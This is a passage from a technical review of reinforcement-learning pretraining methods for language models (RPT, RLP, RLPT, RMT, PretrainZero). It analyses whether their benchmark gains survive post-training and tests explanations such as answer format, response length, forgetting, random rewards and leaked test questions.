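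| RLPT, Llama-3.2-3B | 4.7 | 2.0 | 4.4 | 1.3 |
| RLP, Qwen3-1.7B | 1.2 | 1.7 | 6.9 | 3.4 |

A lead in mathematics is probably easier to lose, since RLVR trains every model directly on mathematics problems. Some tests also became too easy to show differences between the models. After RLVR, all four versions of Qwen3-8B scored about 92% on GSM8K, within 0.4 points of one another.

RLP's lead on knowledge benchmarks halved, mainly because the continued-pretraining baseline recovered. On MMLU with greedy scoring, that baseline rose from 42.0 to 59.0, slightly above the 58.4 of the model that skipped continued pretraining. The RLP model rose from 56.1 to 61.5.

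The best evidence that some of the advantage survives comes from MMLU and MMLU-Pro, because they have over 12,000 questions each. After post-training, RLPT led continued pretraining by 1.8 to 3.4 points on MMLU and by 2.3 to 4.3 on MMLU-Pro, and RLP led by 2.5 to 2.8 points on both. Sampling error alone is very unlikely to produce gaps this large. On AIME25, the RLP model scored 7.05 and the continued-pretraining model 5.89, a difference of about a third of one problem, although Hatamizadeh and colleagues single out that test as having one of the largest improvements.

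### RPT and a baseline that did not recover

Dong and colleagues used a larger model, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, to pick challenging questions for RLVR. They tested each model on 200 questions, allowing up to 32,000 tokens per answer.

| | Before RLVR | After RLVR | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 51.2 | 52.7 | 1.5 |
| After continued pretraining | 10.7 | 13.0 | 2.3 |
| After RPT | 56.3 | 58.3 | 2.0 |

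RPT's lead over its starting model grew by half a point, or one question in 200. With one answer per question, two independent scores on a test of this size have to differ by nearly 10 points to be significant. The required gap is probably smaller here, because the scores are not multiples of half a point and so must be averages over several answers per question. The paper does not give the number of answers. If averaging removed two-thirds of the variance, the most it could remove in Miller's worked example, the required gap would be about 5.6 points, the same as RPT's lead after RLVR. The lead may well be real, but this test is barely large enough to detect it.

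Dong and colleagues conclude that RPT raises the upper bound on what a model can achieve with later RLVR, and that the model quickly transfers its reasoning patterns to new tasks. But their RLVR training ran for sixty updates on 256 questions, which is too little to establish an upper bound, and the RPT model did not improve noticeably faster than the model it was trained from.

The 45-point lead over continued pretraining is much larger, but it has little to do with the merits of RPT, because continued pretraining can stop the model from writing out its reasoning before it answers. The solutions in OmniMATH are short derivations, without the false starts and checks in the long chains of thought that R1-Distill-Qwen-14B had learned to write, and next-token prediction trains the model to write in that terse style. Tang and colleagues left this baseline out of their own study because training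 on plain solutions disrupted a reasoning model's format and made its output incoherent.

A model that scores poorly because its output format is disrupted can still do well after RLVR. The mixed model trained by Tang and colleagues ranked last before RLVR, partly because it sometimes skipped its reasoning. During RLVR, the share of its responses in the correct format rose quickly, and it finished first. The RPT baseline did not recover in this way, perhaps because it had so little RLVR and so few correct answers to learn from.

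Later training can also erase what a model learned from plain solutions. After RLVR, Tang and colleagues tested their sequential and mixed models on 100 problems from the plain-solution data both had trained on. The sequential model got 59.2% right and the mixed model 68.6%. They take this as a sign that the sequential model's second stage overwrote part of what the model learned in the first, and that RLVR did not restore it. With only 100 problems, the size of the gap is uncertain.

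### Greedy and sampled scores disagree on the 12B model

RLP's lead before post-training is largest for the 12B model, but the lead that remains afterwards is the least certain. Hatamizadeh and colleagues report that, with greedy scoring, RLP's knowledge average after post-training was 64.5 and the finished model's was 58.9. With sampled scoring, the finished model was ahead, 66.9 to 64.8.

| After post-training | Finished model, greedy | Finished model, sampled | RLP, greedy | RLP, sampled |
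|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 73.55 | 75.23 | 78.17 | 77.90 |
| MMLU-Pro | 61.78 | 73.21 | 67.38 | 66.96 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 41.41 | 52.15 | 48.00 | 49.62 |
| **Average** | 58.91 | 66.86 | 64.52 | 64.83 |

Most of the reversal comes from MMLU-Pro, where the finished model scored 11.4 points higher with sampling than with greedy decoding. It also gained 10.7 points from sampling on GPQA-Diamond, while the RLP model's scores hardly depended on the method. This makes a mistake in the MMLU-Pro evaluation a less likely explanation than a problem with greedy decoding, which may, for example, have trapped the finished model in repetitive reasoning that never reached an answer. If so, the sampled scores are the better measure, and RLP has no lead in general knowledge. The paper's discussion of these results cites only the greedy average.

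In mathematics, RLP's average lead increased slightly, from 3.9 to 4.8 points, but this increase depends on AMC23, a test of 40 problems. During post-training, the finished model's score on AMC23 fell from 70.6 to 62.2, while the RLP model's rose from 57.2 to 75.0. Without AMC23, the lead shrank from 9.8 to 2.1 points.

When the seven tests are weighted equally and all scores are sampled, RLP averages 70.6 and the finished model 68.7. Without AMC23, they tie at 69.87 and 69.84. A tie would still be respectable, because RLP used far less compute than the finished model's last 200 billion tokens of training. However, Hatamizadeh and colleagues did not post-train the checkpoint that RLP started from, so RLP and the extra 200 billion tokens may both have made little difference.

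### Do the gains compound?

Hatamizadeh and colleagues write several times that RLP's gains "compound" with post-training. This is true in the sense that RLP and post-training together gave a higher average than either did alone. It is not true in the usual sense of the word, in which an early gain makes later gains larger. The gains, in points over the untouched or finished model without post-training, were:

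| | RLP alone | Post-training alone | Sum of the two | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 5.7 | 9.0 | 14.7 | 12.2 |
| Nemotron 12B | 18.5 | 22.5 | 41.0 | 25.3 |

Some shortfall is natural, because scores are harder to raise as they approach the maximum. But the two kinds of training evidently fixed many of the same problems, especially on the 12B model. By the paper's own figures, RLP's relative gain over the untouched 1.7B model fell from 19% before post-training to 8% after, and its gain over continued pretraining fell from 17% to 7%.

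The benefits of ordinary pretraining can compound in later training. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of up to one billion parameters on human chess games, fine-tuned them on synthetic reasoning and then applied reinforcement learning to chess puzzles. The models' rate of improvement during reinforcement learning rose roughly in line with the number of pretraining tokens. They found the same pattern with a one-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics. In the RLP experiments, by contrast, the models with RLP gained less from post-training than the models without it.

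The mathematics results from Tang and colleagues come closest to showing an advantage that grows with later training. RLVR added 10.0 points to the reasoning-only model, 13.4 to the RPT model and 12.4 to the RLPT model. After RLVR, the RPT model beat the reasoning-only model on five of the six competition sets and the RLPT model beat it on all six, so the result does not depend on a single test. Their RLVR stage also had more than twice as many problems as those in the RLP and RLPT papers, and allowed responses of up to 32,000 tokens. The advantage may grow only when post-training is longer or harder.

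However, the advantage could also come from the extra mathematics text or the extra round of reinforcement learning that the RPT and RLPT models had received and the reasoning-only model had not. The mixed model, which had the extra text but not the extra reinforcement learning, finished higher still.

In Tang and colleagues' general-knowledge results, the advantage did not grow with later fine-tuning. RPT's lead over the reasoning-only model on GPQA-Diamond fell from 7.5 points to 0.8, and on MMLU-Pro the two models finished within 0.1 points of each other. RLPT finished 0.6 points behind the reasoning-only model on GPQA-Diamond and 0.9 ahead on MMLU-Pro. Li and colleagues found the opposite pattern on the Qwen models, where the knowledge lead lasted better than the mathematics lead. The choice of hidden text is a plausible reason for the difference, since Li and colleagues used general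 web text and Tang and colleagues used only mathematics.

Comparisons made before post-training don't reliably predict the final result, because leads can shrink, grow or reverse. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) reports the same problem with supervised fine-tuning. With more passes over the same data, a model can score higher before reinforcement learning but improve less during it, sometimes finishing below a model trained with fewer passes.

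### Larger and broader post-training

The original papers used little post-training, even compared with the methods they were testing. In the RLPT experiments, RLVR used only about 3% as many prompts as RLPT. An obvious control would skip RLPT and use the same compute for more RLVR on more problems. Li and colleagues did not run it, so the 2-point advantage over the cold start might disappear with much longer post-training. The 30B results suggest it might also grow.

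All four studies used only mathematics problems for RLVR. None included preference training, in which a model learns from people's judgements about which of two responses is better, or agent tasks, in which it takes many steps with tools such as a web browser or code editor. Either could change the result. Preference training rewards qualities such as clarity and tone, which have little to do with predicting a hidden token. In agent tasks, a model has to respond to new information after each action, whereas RPT, RLP and RLPT train it to make one prediction from a fixed passage.

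The three original papers also report only one training run for each post-trained model. Because the leads are only 1 to 3 points, a second run with a different random seed could change the order of some models.

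## Is the gain a new ability, or better use of what the model already had?

Most of the gain over an untouched base model is probably elicitation, meaning training got the model to show an ability it already had. Putting a few worked examples in the prompt raises a base model's scores on some tests by as much as RLP or RLPT did. This doesn't explain the lead of about 2 points that RLPT keeps over a model that already presents its answers properly. None of the three original papers includes a test of whether those points reflect a new ability.

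### Answer format

A base model has learned to continue text, so it may follow a bare question with another question, or solve a problem without stating the answer in a form the checker accepts. Developers usually avoid this with few-shot prompting, where they put several solved examples before the question and the model copies their form. In zero-shot testing, the model gets only the question. Neither the RLP paper nor the RLPT paper mentions solved examples in its test prompts, so both groups presumably tested zero-shot.

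The developers' own reports therefore give a second measurement of the same base models. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives Qwen3's scores with five examples in the prompt for MMLU and MMLU-Pro and four for GSM8K. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) gives the scores for the 12B Nemotron model. In the table, each arrow runs from the zero-shot score without RLP or RLPT to the zero-shot score with it, and the "few-shot" columns show the developers' scores for the base model. The RLP scores on MMLU and MMLU-Pro use greedy decoding.

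| | MMLU | MMLU, few-shot | MMLU-Pro | MMLU-Pro, few-shot | GSM8K | GSM8K, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLP, Qwen3-1.7B | 50.08 → 56.14 | 62.63 | 28.17 → 34.62 | 36.76 | 54.16 → 74.48 | 75.44 |
| RLP, Qwen3-14B | 76.56 → 80.59 | 81.05 | 59.20 → 65.53 | 61.03 | 90.36 → 94.04 | 92.49 |
| RLP, Nemotron 12B | 54.12 → 78.76 | 78.24 | 24.16 → 53.13 | 63.98 | 72.31 → 85.98 | 91.66 |
| RLPT, Qwen3-1.7B | 41.97 → 61.28 | 62.63 | 21.73 → 41.68 | 36.76 | 58.89 → 77.20 | 75.44 |
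| RLPT, Qwen3-8B | 48.93 → 78.81 | 76.89 | 42.11 → 65.08 | 56.73 | 79.37 → 90.17 | 89.84 |

On MMLU, few-shot prompting could account for nearly all of the gain. RLPT raised Qwen3-8B's score by 29.9 points, and few-shot prompting raises the original model's score by 28.0, or 94% as much. For Nemotron, the figure is 98%. In the other three rows, the original model with examples scores higher than the trained model without them. Even after RLP and full post-training, the 1.7B model reached only 61.50, about a point below the original model's score with five examples.

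The results on GSM8K are similar, except that examples account for only 58% of the small gain on the 14B model. On MMLU-Pro, examples account for all of the gain in the RLP rows for the 1.7B and Nemotron models. They account for only 75% and 64% of RLPT's gains, and 29% of RLP's gain on the 14B model. These percentages are upper limits on how much of each gain is due to format, because worked examples can also prompt a model to reason.

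Nemotron's zero-shot scores are probably so low because of the testing software. NVIDIA tested its base models with lm-evaluation-harness and its finished reasoning models with NeMo-Skills. Hatamizadeh and colleagues, most of whom also work at NVIDIA, used NeMo-Skills for everything, including the base models. The developers' scores seem reliable. When NVIDIA tested Qwen3-8B-Base, it got 76.44 on MMLU and 56.27 on MMLU-Pro, both within half a point of the Qwen team's figures, though its GSM8K score was almost 6 points lower.

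However, a model can exceed its few-shot score without further training. The original Qwen3-14B scored 44.44 on GPQA-Diamond without examples in the RLP paper, while the Qwen team reports 39.90 on GPQA with five examples. Short worked solutions in the examples can lead a model to reason too briefly.

The MMLU-Pro gains beyond the few-shot score are the most likely to reflect more than format. Qwen3-8B scored 8.4 points above its few-shot score after RLPT, but it had already reached 62.39 after the cold start, so RLPT itself added only 2.7 of those points. Qwen3-14B, which had no cold start, scored 4.5 points above its few-shot score after RLP with greedy scoring, but only 0.7 above with sampled scoring.

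Better reasoning about the answer options could produce such a gain without any new knowledge. NVIDIA gave an earlier eight-billion-parameter Nemotron model 100 billion tokens of ordinary training, with 5% of the data replaced by synthetic logic and reading-comprehension questions. Its MMLU-Pro score rose from 44.24 to 56.36, while its MMLU score rose by only 0.3 points.

The three methods also differ in how directly they teach an answer format. RPT trains the model to put its prediction in a box, the format the mathematics checkers look for. RLPT trains the model to reason first and then mark its answer with tags. The RLP prompt instructs the model to think briefly and then continue the text "rather than jumping to a final boxed answer", so RLP doesn't teach the boxed format directly. It may still teach the model to follow an instruction and to finish its reasoning before moving on.

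Format explains less of the gain once every model has learned to answer properly. The RLPT model still led the cold-start model by a little over 2 points after both went through the same RLVR. The developers' scores therefore account for most of the large gains over untouched models, but much less of small leads like this one.

### Response length

A model can also score higher because it has learned to write out more of its working. In RLP, increasing the limit on thought length during training from 64 to 2,048 tokens raised the overall average by 31 points, nearly four times RLP's gain over the untouched model at the higher limit.

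With thoughts limited to 64 tokens, the average on four mathematics tests fell from 36.0 to 1.1, while the average on knowledge tests fell from 32.1 to 21.9. Mathematics problems usually need several lines of working, whereas a multiple-choice answer can be a single letter. The larger drop in mathematics is therefore better explained by the model learning to stop too soon than by it losing its ability to do arithmetic, and a longer limit may have raised scores partly by training the model to finish its answers. MATH-500 was 37 points higher with a 1,024-token limit than with a 512-token limit, while MMLU was only 6 points higher.

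Training with short thoughts can still raise mathematics scores, as it did in RLPT. Li and colleagues allowed up to 8,192 tokens per response, but the average in training stayed below 250, where the scale of their length chart ends. The low limits in RLP therefore probably did harm by cutting thoughts off before the end. On Qwen3-8B, RLPT responses grew longer during training. Li and colleagues call this a mild form of test-time scaling, in which a model does better by writing more before it answers. They say the effect is mild because web text requires less reasoning than competition problems.

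Neither paper reports how long the models' answers were on the tests themselves, so readers cannot tell how much of a gain came from better reasoning and how much from longer reasoning.

### Reasoning habits

Dong and colleagues argue that RPT teaches a different kind of reasoning. Their evidence is the count of six groups of keywords. The RPT model used 161.8% more hypothesis keywords and 26.2% more deduction keywords than the starting model, which used more "breakdown" keywords.

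These differences may also come from the tasks, since the starting model was solving problems while the trained model was predicting tokens. Predicting a token gives a model little reason to write "break this down", one of the two breakdown keywords, and the prompt itself includes the instruction to "find the most probable next token". To isolate the effect of training, Dong and colleagues would have needed to give both models the same task, preferably ordinary problems like those in the benchmarks.

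The keywords are also a poor measure of reasoning. The deduction group includes "finally" and "summarize", and "etc." counts as divergent thinking. In one transcript in the paper, the RPT model has to predict the next token in a lesson on fractions. It lists a second fraction, a backslash, another multiplication sign and the end of the thought as possibilities, writes "Wait" several times and predicts "4". The response would score well for reflection and for changing strategy, but most of it is guessing about layout.

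A more direct test would replace the model's thoughts with thoughts written for a different passage. If the model predicts just as well, the content of its own thoughts isn't improving its predictions. None of the three papers reports this test.

### Less forgetting

Another explanation is that reinforcement learning does less damage to a model's existing abilities than continued pretraining does. In support, Li and colleagues cite *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025), which compared models fine-tuned on a new task with either reinforcement learning or supervised training. At similar performance on the new task, the models trained with reinforcement learning had lost less of their other abilities.

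Shenfeld and colleagues found that models forgot more the further their outputs on the new task moved from those of the original model. They measured this distance with the KL divergence, which is zero when two models give identical probabilities and grows as they diverge. On-policy reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own responses, tends to keep the distance small because it can only reinforce what the model already sometimes writes, while supervised training can pull a model towards text it would never have written. In a small-scale experiment, supervised training on examples chosen to keep the divergence low caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so the distance seems to matter more than the algorithm.

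This fits the collapse of the RPT baseline, which had moved far from its usual style during continued pretraining on terse solutions. It fits the RLPT baselines less well. After the cold start, continued pretraining lowered Qwen3-8B's score by only 0.25 points on MMLU, but by 3.0 on MATH-500 and 3.5 on GPQA-Diamond. The model apparently kept its knowledge but lost some of its skill at writing out solutions, which RLVR could then partly restore.

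The RLP baseline's drop on MMLU also seems more likely to come from a change in how the model answers than from lost knowledge. Continued pretraining lowered the 1.7B model's greedy score by 8.1 points on MMLU but by only 0.4 on MMLU-Pro, which covers similar subjects. Both of its MMLU scores, before and after that training, were far below the 62.63 that the original model gets when its prompt includes examples.

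Reinforcement learning also lowered scores in some of these experiments. The RLP run with 64-token thoughts was on-policy and severely lowered the model's mathematics scores. When Li and colleagues ran RPT on web text from the same cold start, Qwen3-1.7B's MMLU score fell by 4.3 points, compared with 1.1 for continued pretraining. Hatamizadeh and colleagues also tried penalizing the model for moving away from the original, which did not help. The average score was 41.4 at both penalty strengths and 42.2 without a penalty.

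Less forgetting can explain why a model loses less, but not why RLPT finished about 2.5 points above the cold-start model it started from. Neither group reports the KL divergence between its trained and starting models, which would be the direct test of Shenfeld and colleagues' account.

### Would a random reward work as well?

Researchers have debated the same question about RLVR since 2025. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues found that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, and rewarding wrong answers raised it by 24.1. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1. Random and wrong-answer rewards often failed to improve Llama and OLMo models.

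Shao and colleagues argue that training amplified a habit the Qwen model already had. The model often wrote code as part of its reasoning, without running it, and did better when it did. The share of responses containing code rose from 65% to over 90%. A random reward favours no response on average, but GRPO limits how far each update can move a token's probability, and they say this limit favours behaviour that is already common.

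Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025) replied, in *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, that several papers of this kind had reported starting scores well below what the same models get in careful tests. Part of the apparent gain therefore came only from correcting the answer format. The zero-shot scores for RLP and RLPT have the same problem.

None of the RPT, RLP and RLPT papers reports a random-reward control. Some of their results suggest that the accuracy of the reward matters little. RPT reportedly did about as well when wrong tokens earned a partial reward. With the two much smaller judges, RLPT's gain over the cold start was still 88% and 63% of its gain with the 120-billion-parameter judge. RLPT may not need a strong judge, or much of its gain may not depend on good judgement at all. Testing it with a judge that gives random scores would show which is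 true.

However, Li and colleagues' run of RPT on web text lowered the average score, even though it used the same starting model and training settings as RLPT. Running GRPO on web text is therefore not enough by itself to raise the average. But this comparison was not designed as a control, and RPT also has the model predict a token instead of a sentence.

Results outside the Qwen family also help, since random rewards worked best on Qwen. RPT used only a Qwen-based model, but RLP also worked on Nemotron. Hatamizadeh and colleagues present this as independent evidence because Nemotron has a different architecture and training data. The data were not fully independent, however, because NVIDIA used Qwen models, alongside models from DeepSeek and Microsoft, to rephrase web pages, write questions from academic texts and generate science problems. Some of those problems were variations on the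 GSM8K and MATH training sets, and NVIDIA rewrote others in the style of MMLU and MMLU-Pro. RLP may therefore have brought out skills that Nemotron had already learned from this material.

Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct is the better test, because random rewards often failed to improve Llama models. After RLPT, it scored 2.5 points above its cold start, about the same gain as for the two Qwen models. This is the strongest evidence that RLPT's gain isn't specific to Qwen, although it comes from one small model and one training run.

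### Leaked test questions

A model that saw the test during pretraining can appear to improve at reasoning when it has only become better at recalling answers. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Wu, Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It completed the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen's rate fell to zero on a newer test published after its release. When they trained Qwen on freshly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards gave steady improvement. This suggests that some of the gains from training with random rewards came from memorised questions.

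That finding concerns Qwen2.5, whereas RLP and RLPT used Qwen3. But the Qwen team used Qwen2.5 models, including the mathematical ones, to write trillions of tokens of Qwen3's training text, so Qwen3 could have picked up problems that Qwen2.5 had memorised. Li and colleagues removed text from the RLPT training data that overlapped with their benchmarks, but this can't remove what the starting model had already learned.

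Leaks should affect every version of the same starting model, so they cast more doubt on gains over an untouched model than on comparisons between methods. But a reward for predicting hidden text may favour recall, because a model can earn it by remembering the passage. AIME25 is probably the mathematics test least affected by leaks, since the competition took place only months before Qwen3's release. Gains on AIME25 were also the smallest and least certain.

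### Many attempts per question

Pass@k with a large k can separate new abilities from old ones. If a base model solves a problem at least once in 256 attempts, it could already produce the solution, and training that makes it succeed on the first attempt has only made good answers more likely. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* Models trained with RLVR did better with one attempt, but base models overtook them as k grew into the tens or hundreds. Training seemed to narrow the range of problems that the models could solve, while distillation from a stronger model could widen it.

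There have been two main replies to the earlier result. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks. The trained model solved some problems that the starting model failed however many attempts it had, so the earlier result may have come from short training on mathematics alone. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) object to the measure because a model given hundreds of attempts can reach the correct whole-number answer by faulty reasoning. When they also required the reasoning to be correct, as judged by another model, the model trained with RLVR stayed ahead at every k on recent AIME problems.

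The studies of held-out text use much smaller values of k. Hatamizadeh and colleagues report only pass@1, and Dong and colleagues report pass@8 only for prompts that they tried before training. The September 2025 version of RLPT reports results up to pass@8, which rose less than pass@1. This would be expected if the method mostly made existing answers more likely, but eight attempts are too few to find the limits of a base model. NVIDIA reports that the 12B Nemotron base model solved 17 of the 30 problems on AIME 2024 at least once in 32 attempts, so there were many correct answers that later training could make more likely.

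### An experiment to separate the explanations

A decisive experiment would start from a base model with public pretraining data, such as an OLMo model, so that researchers could search the data for test questions. A short cold start would teach the model the answer format. Researchers would then train separate copies with RLPT, RLVR, continued pretraining and a version of RLPT with shuffled rewards. The shuffled version would calculate rewards for the eight responses to each prompt as usual, then assign them at random among those eight. The model would get just as many rewards, but each response's reward would no longer depend on its own prediction. The same method would work for RPT and RLP.

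The researchers would test every copy in the same ways, and each explanation predicts a different result:

| If the gain comes from | RLPT's lead should |
|---|---|
| Answer format | disappear when every model gets worked examples |
| Longer responses | disappear when every model has the same number of tokens |
| Reinforcement learning with any reward | disappear against the shuffled version |
| Less forgetting | appear against continued pretraining but not against the starting model |
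| Leaked tests | disappear on problems written after pretraining |
| Making existing answers more likely | disappear at several hundred attempts per problem |
| A new ability | survive all of these tests |

The leads being tested are only 2 or 3 points, so each version would need several training runs and large tests. The shuffled-reward run is the most urgent because no published result can replace it. It is also feasible for a small model, since about the first 380 GPU hours of RLPT on Qwen3-1.7B produced nearly two-thirds of its gain over the cold start.

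## Does it matter which text and which parts of it are predicted?

The choice of text seems to matter less than which parts the model must predict and how its predictions are graded. RLP produced similar gains on six very different collections of text. But switching from RPT to RLPT on the same web text raised the average score by 3.6 points, and one way of choosing which tokens to predict in Wikipedia articles stopped the model from learning at all.

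### Six collections of text

Hatamizadeh and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with RLP separately on six collections, using 170 million tokens of each and the same settings. The overall score is the mean of the other three columns.

| Training text | Mathematics | Knowledge, greedy | Knowledge, sampled | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untouched model) | 35.96 | 34.50 | 32.11 | 34.19 |
| OmniMATH (competition problems) | 46.48 | 40.27 | 37.54 | 41.43 |
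| OpenThoughts (reasoning examples) | 47.64 | 40.84 | 35.88 | 41.45 |
| Nemotron-CrossThink (mathematics and general reasoning) | 49.76 | 42.54 | 37.78 | 43.36 |
| Academic papers | 47.68 | 40.59 | 36.87 | 41.71 |
| Mathematics textbooks | 48.07 | 40.46 | 36.32 | 41.62 |
| Web crawl | 48.87 | 40.75 | 36.77 | 42.13 |

All six raised the overall score, by 7.2 to 9.2 points, and the best and worst are only 1.9 points apart. (An appendix to the paper gives OpenThoughts 40.66, which agrees with the scores it lists for individual tests. That figure would widen the range to 2.7 points.)

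Most of these differences could be chance. The four RLP runs that differed only in how fast the slow copy was updated, and so were in effect repeats, spanned 0.7 points. Without CrossThink, the scores in the table span the same range. CrossThink's lead of 1.2 points is more likely to be real, but it is small compared with the effect of other settings. When Hatamizadeh and colleagues compared RLP with RPT, their RLP run on CrossThink reached a mathematics average of 45.95, lower than any of the six in the table.

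The subject of the text also had little effect on which tests improved. With greedy scoring, MMLU rose from 50.1 to between 55.7 and 56.7 whichever collection the model was trained on. Training on academic papers raised the score only 0.6 points more than training on competition mathematics, although MMLU covers 57 subjects. If the model were learning facts from its training text, the papers should have helped much more than the mathematics. This fits the view that most of RLP's gain over an untouched model comes from drawing out abilities the model already had.

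Hatamizadeh and colleagues also trained on the mathematics and science parts of CrossThink separately:

| Part of CrossThink | Mathematics | Knowledge, greedy | Knowledge, sampled | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics only | 48.23 | 41.64 | 36.77 | 42.21 |
| Science only | 49.17 | 39.65 | 38.26 | 42.36 |
| Both | 49.76 | 42.54 | 37.78 | 43.36 |

The paper states that training on science alone gave weaker mathematics results than training on mathematics alone, but its scores put science ahead by 0.9 points. On the knowledge tests, mathematics text did better with greedy scoring and science text with sampled scoring. Using both gave the best overall score, by 1.0 point, so a mixture may help slightly.

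The web-crawl result is weaker evidence about ordinary web text than it seems. Hatamizadeh and colleagues call the collection "purely non-reasoning", but their description refers to question-and-answer pairs from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Such pairs resemble the tests, and predicting a token inside an answer is close to answering the question. The academic papers are probably better evidence that RLP works on text without this structure, and training on them gave a score only 0.4 points lower. But of the six collections, only CrossThink has a continued-pretraining baseline on the same text, so it is unclear how much of the gain from the academic papers was due to RLP.

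### Tokens, sentences and spans

A longer target can require more inference. In the passage about electric force, a model can guess " size" from the phrasing, but to predict the next sentence it has to recognise Coulomb's law. A longer target is also harder to match. A model with an 80% chance of getting each token right would reproduce a 20-token sentence about 1% of the time.

RLPT's judge accepts different wording, but the next sentence may still be unpredictable. After stating Coulomb's law, a writer might give the formula, an example or some history, and a judge would rightly treat these as different in meaning. Li and colleagues acknowledge that text with little to reason about is a limitation. On such text, hiding a sentence instead of a token mostly makes the guess harder.

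In direct comparisons, RLPT clearly beat RPT on web text, but Tang and colleagues found the two within a point of each other on mathematical solutions, where the next step often follows from the previous one. In both comparisons, the methods differed in grading as well as target length, so neither comparison isolates the effect of length.

In *PretrainZero*, Xing, Fan and colleagues (2025) came closer by using exact matching for both lengths. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on Wikipedia without a cold start, hiding either one token at a random position or a random span of several words. Hiding single tokens gave better MMLU-Pro scores and steadier training. However, the model could see the text after a hidden span but not the text after a hidden token. That extra context should have made the spans easier to predict, so the result suggests longer targets don't help when researchers choose them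 at random and require an exact match.

### Choosing tokens by entropy

Xing and colleagues also tried a rule like RPT's entropy filter on Wikipedia, choosing positions from the 20% with the highest entropy. Training collapsed, as all the responses to each prompt came to earn the same reward and the model stopped learning. Training on randomly chosen positions continued normally.

Their explanation is that high-entropy tokens in OmniMATH tend to be difficult but learnable, while many in Wikipedia are just unpredictable. For example, a date of birth in a biography may have high entropy, but a model can't work it out by reasoning. The starting model probably matters too. When Li and colleagues ran RPT with an entropy filter on web text, the average fell by only 1 point and they did not report a collapse, perhaps because their model had been through a cold start.

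*Reinforcement Mid-Training* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) keeps RPT's exact-match reward but uses entropy to decide when the model should see each token. The method, RMT, sorts tokens into easy, medium and hard groups. It favours easy and medium tokens for the first 30% of training, gradually shifts towards hard ones until 70% of the way through, and then keeps the proportions fixed.

RMT also limits how long the model reasons. The prompt asks for an exact number of tokens, which falls during training according to this formula:

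budget = 800 × 0.2^(t/T)

Here t is the current step and T is the total number of steps, so the budget is 800 tokens at the start, about 360 halfway through and 160 at the end. The length-based part of the reward is highest when the response matches the budget and falls to zero at twice the budget.

Finally, RMT trains on the remaining tokens in the text by ordinary next-token prediction:

total loss = reinforcement learning loss + 0.1 × next-token prediction loss

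Tian and colleagues trained for ten passes over 4,051 OmniMATH samples and measured next-token accuracy on 200 others. Each score below is an average across the easy, medium and hard groups.

| Next-token accuracy (%) | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training, without reasoning | 31.13 | 35.84 |
| RPT | 35.85 | – |
| RMT | 46.87 | 59.12 |
| RMT without the token budget | 40.24 | 48.68 |
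| RMT without the easy-to-hard order | 43.22 | 47.83 |
| RMT without the next-token prediction loss | 33.84 | 42.40 |

The headline gain of 64.91% is a relative increase, from 35.85 to 59.12, or 23.3 points. It compares RMT on Qwen3-14B with RPT on the older R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. When both methods start from the older model, RMT leads by 11.0 points, or 31%. The claim about reasoning length holds for both models, with RMT's responses averaging 186 and 188 tokens against 872 for RPT.

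The next-token prediction loss matters more than the choice of tokens. Without that loss, RMT on R1-Distill-Qwen-14B scores 13.0 points lower, which puts it 2.0 points below RPT. Removing the easy-to-hard order lowers its score by only 3.7 points. Ten passes of ordinary training on OmniMATH should make a model better at predicting OmniMATH, but Tian and colleagues include no baseline with only that training. The test may also be very small. Many group scores equal simple fractions (27.27% is 3/11, 29.41% is 5/17 and 76.92% is 10/13), which suggests that some groups contained only a few dozen tokens.

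Long reasoning can be of little help with an ambiguous token, as one of their examples shows. The text is a solution to a problem about students leaving a row of seats. It is cut off after "to exit the row is the", and the actual next word is "probability". The RPT model generated 1,376 tokens, going through "number", "reciprocal" and "case" before predicting "same". The RMT model predicted the correct word in 165 tokens.

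### Mathematics after reinforcement mid-training

Tian and colleagues then trained each model on 4,096 Skywork mathematics problems with GRPO and tested it on 600 others.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 23.00 | 51.00 |
| RPT | 23.17 | 48.50 |
| RMT, from R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 24.08 | 54.67 |
| Qwen3-14B | 12.84 | 54.17 |
| RMT, from Qwen3-14B | 25.17 | 64.33 |

The claimed 18.76% gain is the 10.2-point lead over Qwen3-14B in the last two rows. Sampling error alone would rarely produce a gap that large on 600 questions. The 3.7-point lead over R1-Distill-Qwen-14B could be due to chance. RPT scored 2.5 points below its starting model, whereas Dong and colleagues had found a 5.6-point lead on a smaller Skywork test.

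The response length limit may explain part of RMT's lead. Tian and colleagues allowed 4,096 tokens per response in this stage, while Dong and colleagues allowed 32,000 in their test. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B scored 51.2 in Dong and colleagues' test, but only 23.00 in Tian and colleagues' test before post-training. The questions differed, but the 4,096-token limit probably cut off many answers. RMT had already taught its models to reason briefly, which would help under a tight limit even if their reasoning was no better. A test with a 32,000-token limit would show how much of the 10-point lead remains.

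### Learning which spans to hide

Xing and colleagues responded to the failure of entropy-based selection by having the model choose its own exercises. In their method, PretrainZero, the model reads a Wikipedia paragraph and selects a span of one or more words to hide. The same model then tries eight times to fill the gap, using the text on both sides. Each attempt earns 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise. The reward for choosing the span is:

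reward = 1 − (share of the eight attempts that are correct), or 0 if none is correct

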